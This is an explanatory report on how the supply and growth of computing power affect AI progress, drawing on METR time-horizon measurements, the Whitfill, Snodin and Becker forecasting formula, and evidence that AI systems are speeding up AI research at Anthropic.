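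Computing power can change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Computing power was scarce at the time, and Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate. In a glut, owners would have even more reason to rent their chips to rivals.

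The leading AI developers could also keep adding computing power for a while after an order cut by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most probably used less than half. If the world total grew by only 50% in a year, a developer that doubled its share from 15% to 30% would still triple its computing power.

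That option is temporary and costs money. Some of the other chips run the software that selects posts and advertisements on social media, a profitable use that Meta, for one, would not readily give up. If the top two developers kept growing a third faster than the industry, they would hold about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

### From computing power to capability

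Researchers often measure AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Computing power also grew exponentially over that period.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if the growth in computing power slowed. They start with two assumptions. One is that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*:

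*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The other is that better algorithms come from running experiments, which also need computing power. New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so the number of experiments has to keep growing to sustain progress. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

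If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's computing power, the two effects add up:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Since *Y* and compute had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ must have been constant. Growth in capability is then proportional to growth in compute. Halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time that the horizon takes to double.

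The rough estimates are 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every 6.8 months, close to what METR had observed. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles about every 13.6 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use similar algorithms, so their differences should come mainly from compute. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The gains were smaller for the largest models, which may mean γ falls as compute grows.

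OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast implies that compute growth will slow around 2028. Under that forecast, the formula predicts that systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If γ falls with scale, the delays grow, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

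The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long the slumps in the tables would delay AI progress. If the trend continued, the world would have about 393 million H100 equivalents by the middle of 2029. After two years without growth in additions, it would reach that number at the end of 2030, a delay of about a year and a half. Halving orders in 2028 alone would delay progress by less than a month if orders then returned to trend. Both estimates assume that AI developers' share of the total is the same in every scenario, so a developer that outbid other users would face a shorter delay.

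### What METR measured in 2026

AI time horizons no longer follow the trend of doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

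Compute growth can't explain this under the formula. Tenfold growth in the time horizon would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and expected a similar rate in 2026. Either each unit of compute now produces more progress, or something besides compute contributes much more than it used to. Less compute could still slow AI progress, but past growth rates are no longer a reliable way to estimate by how much.

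The forecast of 2033 for month-long tasks also looks too late. A month is about 167 working hours, so a system with a 27-hour horizon needs another 2.6 doublings:

| Time horizon doubles every | Month-long tasks arrive around |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest rate) | September 2027 |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 rate) | June 2028 |
| 14 months (half the 2019–2025 rate) | end of 2029 |

Measurement errors could shift these dates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If they are 2.3 times too long, month-long tasks would arrive in 2031 at the slowest rate in the table, still two years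 before 2033.

Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks got steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts doubt on the assumption that γ was constant while systems passed through the easy range. It doesn't explain the latest speed-up, because the best systems had already passed 30 minutes when the speed-up began.

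A more serious doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest rate but nearly six years if the horizon doubled every 14 months. If Naam is right, a long slump in chip orders could delay the practical use of AI by far more than the table suggests.

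### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress is limited by experiments rather than by the number of researchers. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, so the assumption may not hold for much longer.

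There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

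Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. Anthropic's computing power was also growing fast, so the finding doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

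An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds research labour to the formula. With OpenAI's staff growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems made research labour grow tenfold a year, the cut would be roughly 30%.

Better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. In GATE, software advances improve every chip in use, not just those bought afterwards as with hardware advances. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect progress to depend more on algorithms if AI investments fail to earn enough and companies cut back. They cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year (range two to six). At three times a year, about 13 months of software progress would make up for the computing power lost in the two-year slump, but only if software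 kept improving at its old pace with far fewer chips for experiments.

Economists have only rough guesses at how much research would slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. By that rule, a developer with 30% of the compute it had expected would do research at about 55% of the expected speed. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgements, not measurements. It also assumes that more capable models speed up research by up to tenfold, so if a slump came after AI had taken over most of the research, research would slow from a much faster pace.

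AI systems that do research also run on the same chips as other AI systems. A developer that can't get new chips can run fewer of these AI researchers and fewer experiments for them to learn from. If the number of AI researchers grew only as fast as computing power, halving the growth of compute would slow both inputs equally, and the formula would again halve the growth of the time horizon. Progress would depend less on chips only to the extent that AI researchers became more capable without more hardware, or needed less computing power to run.
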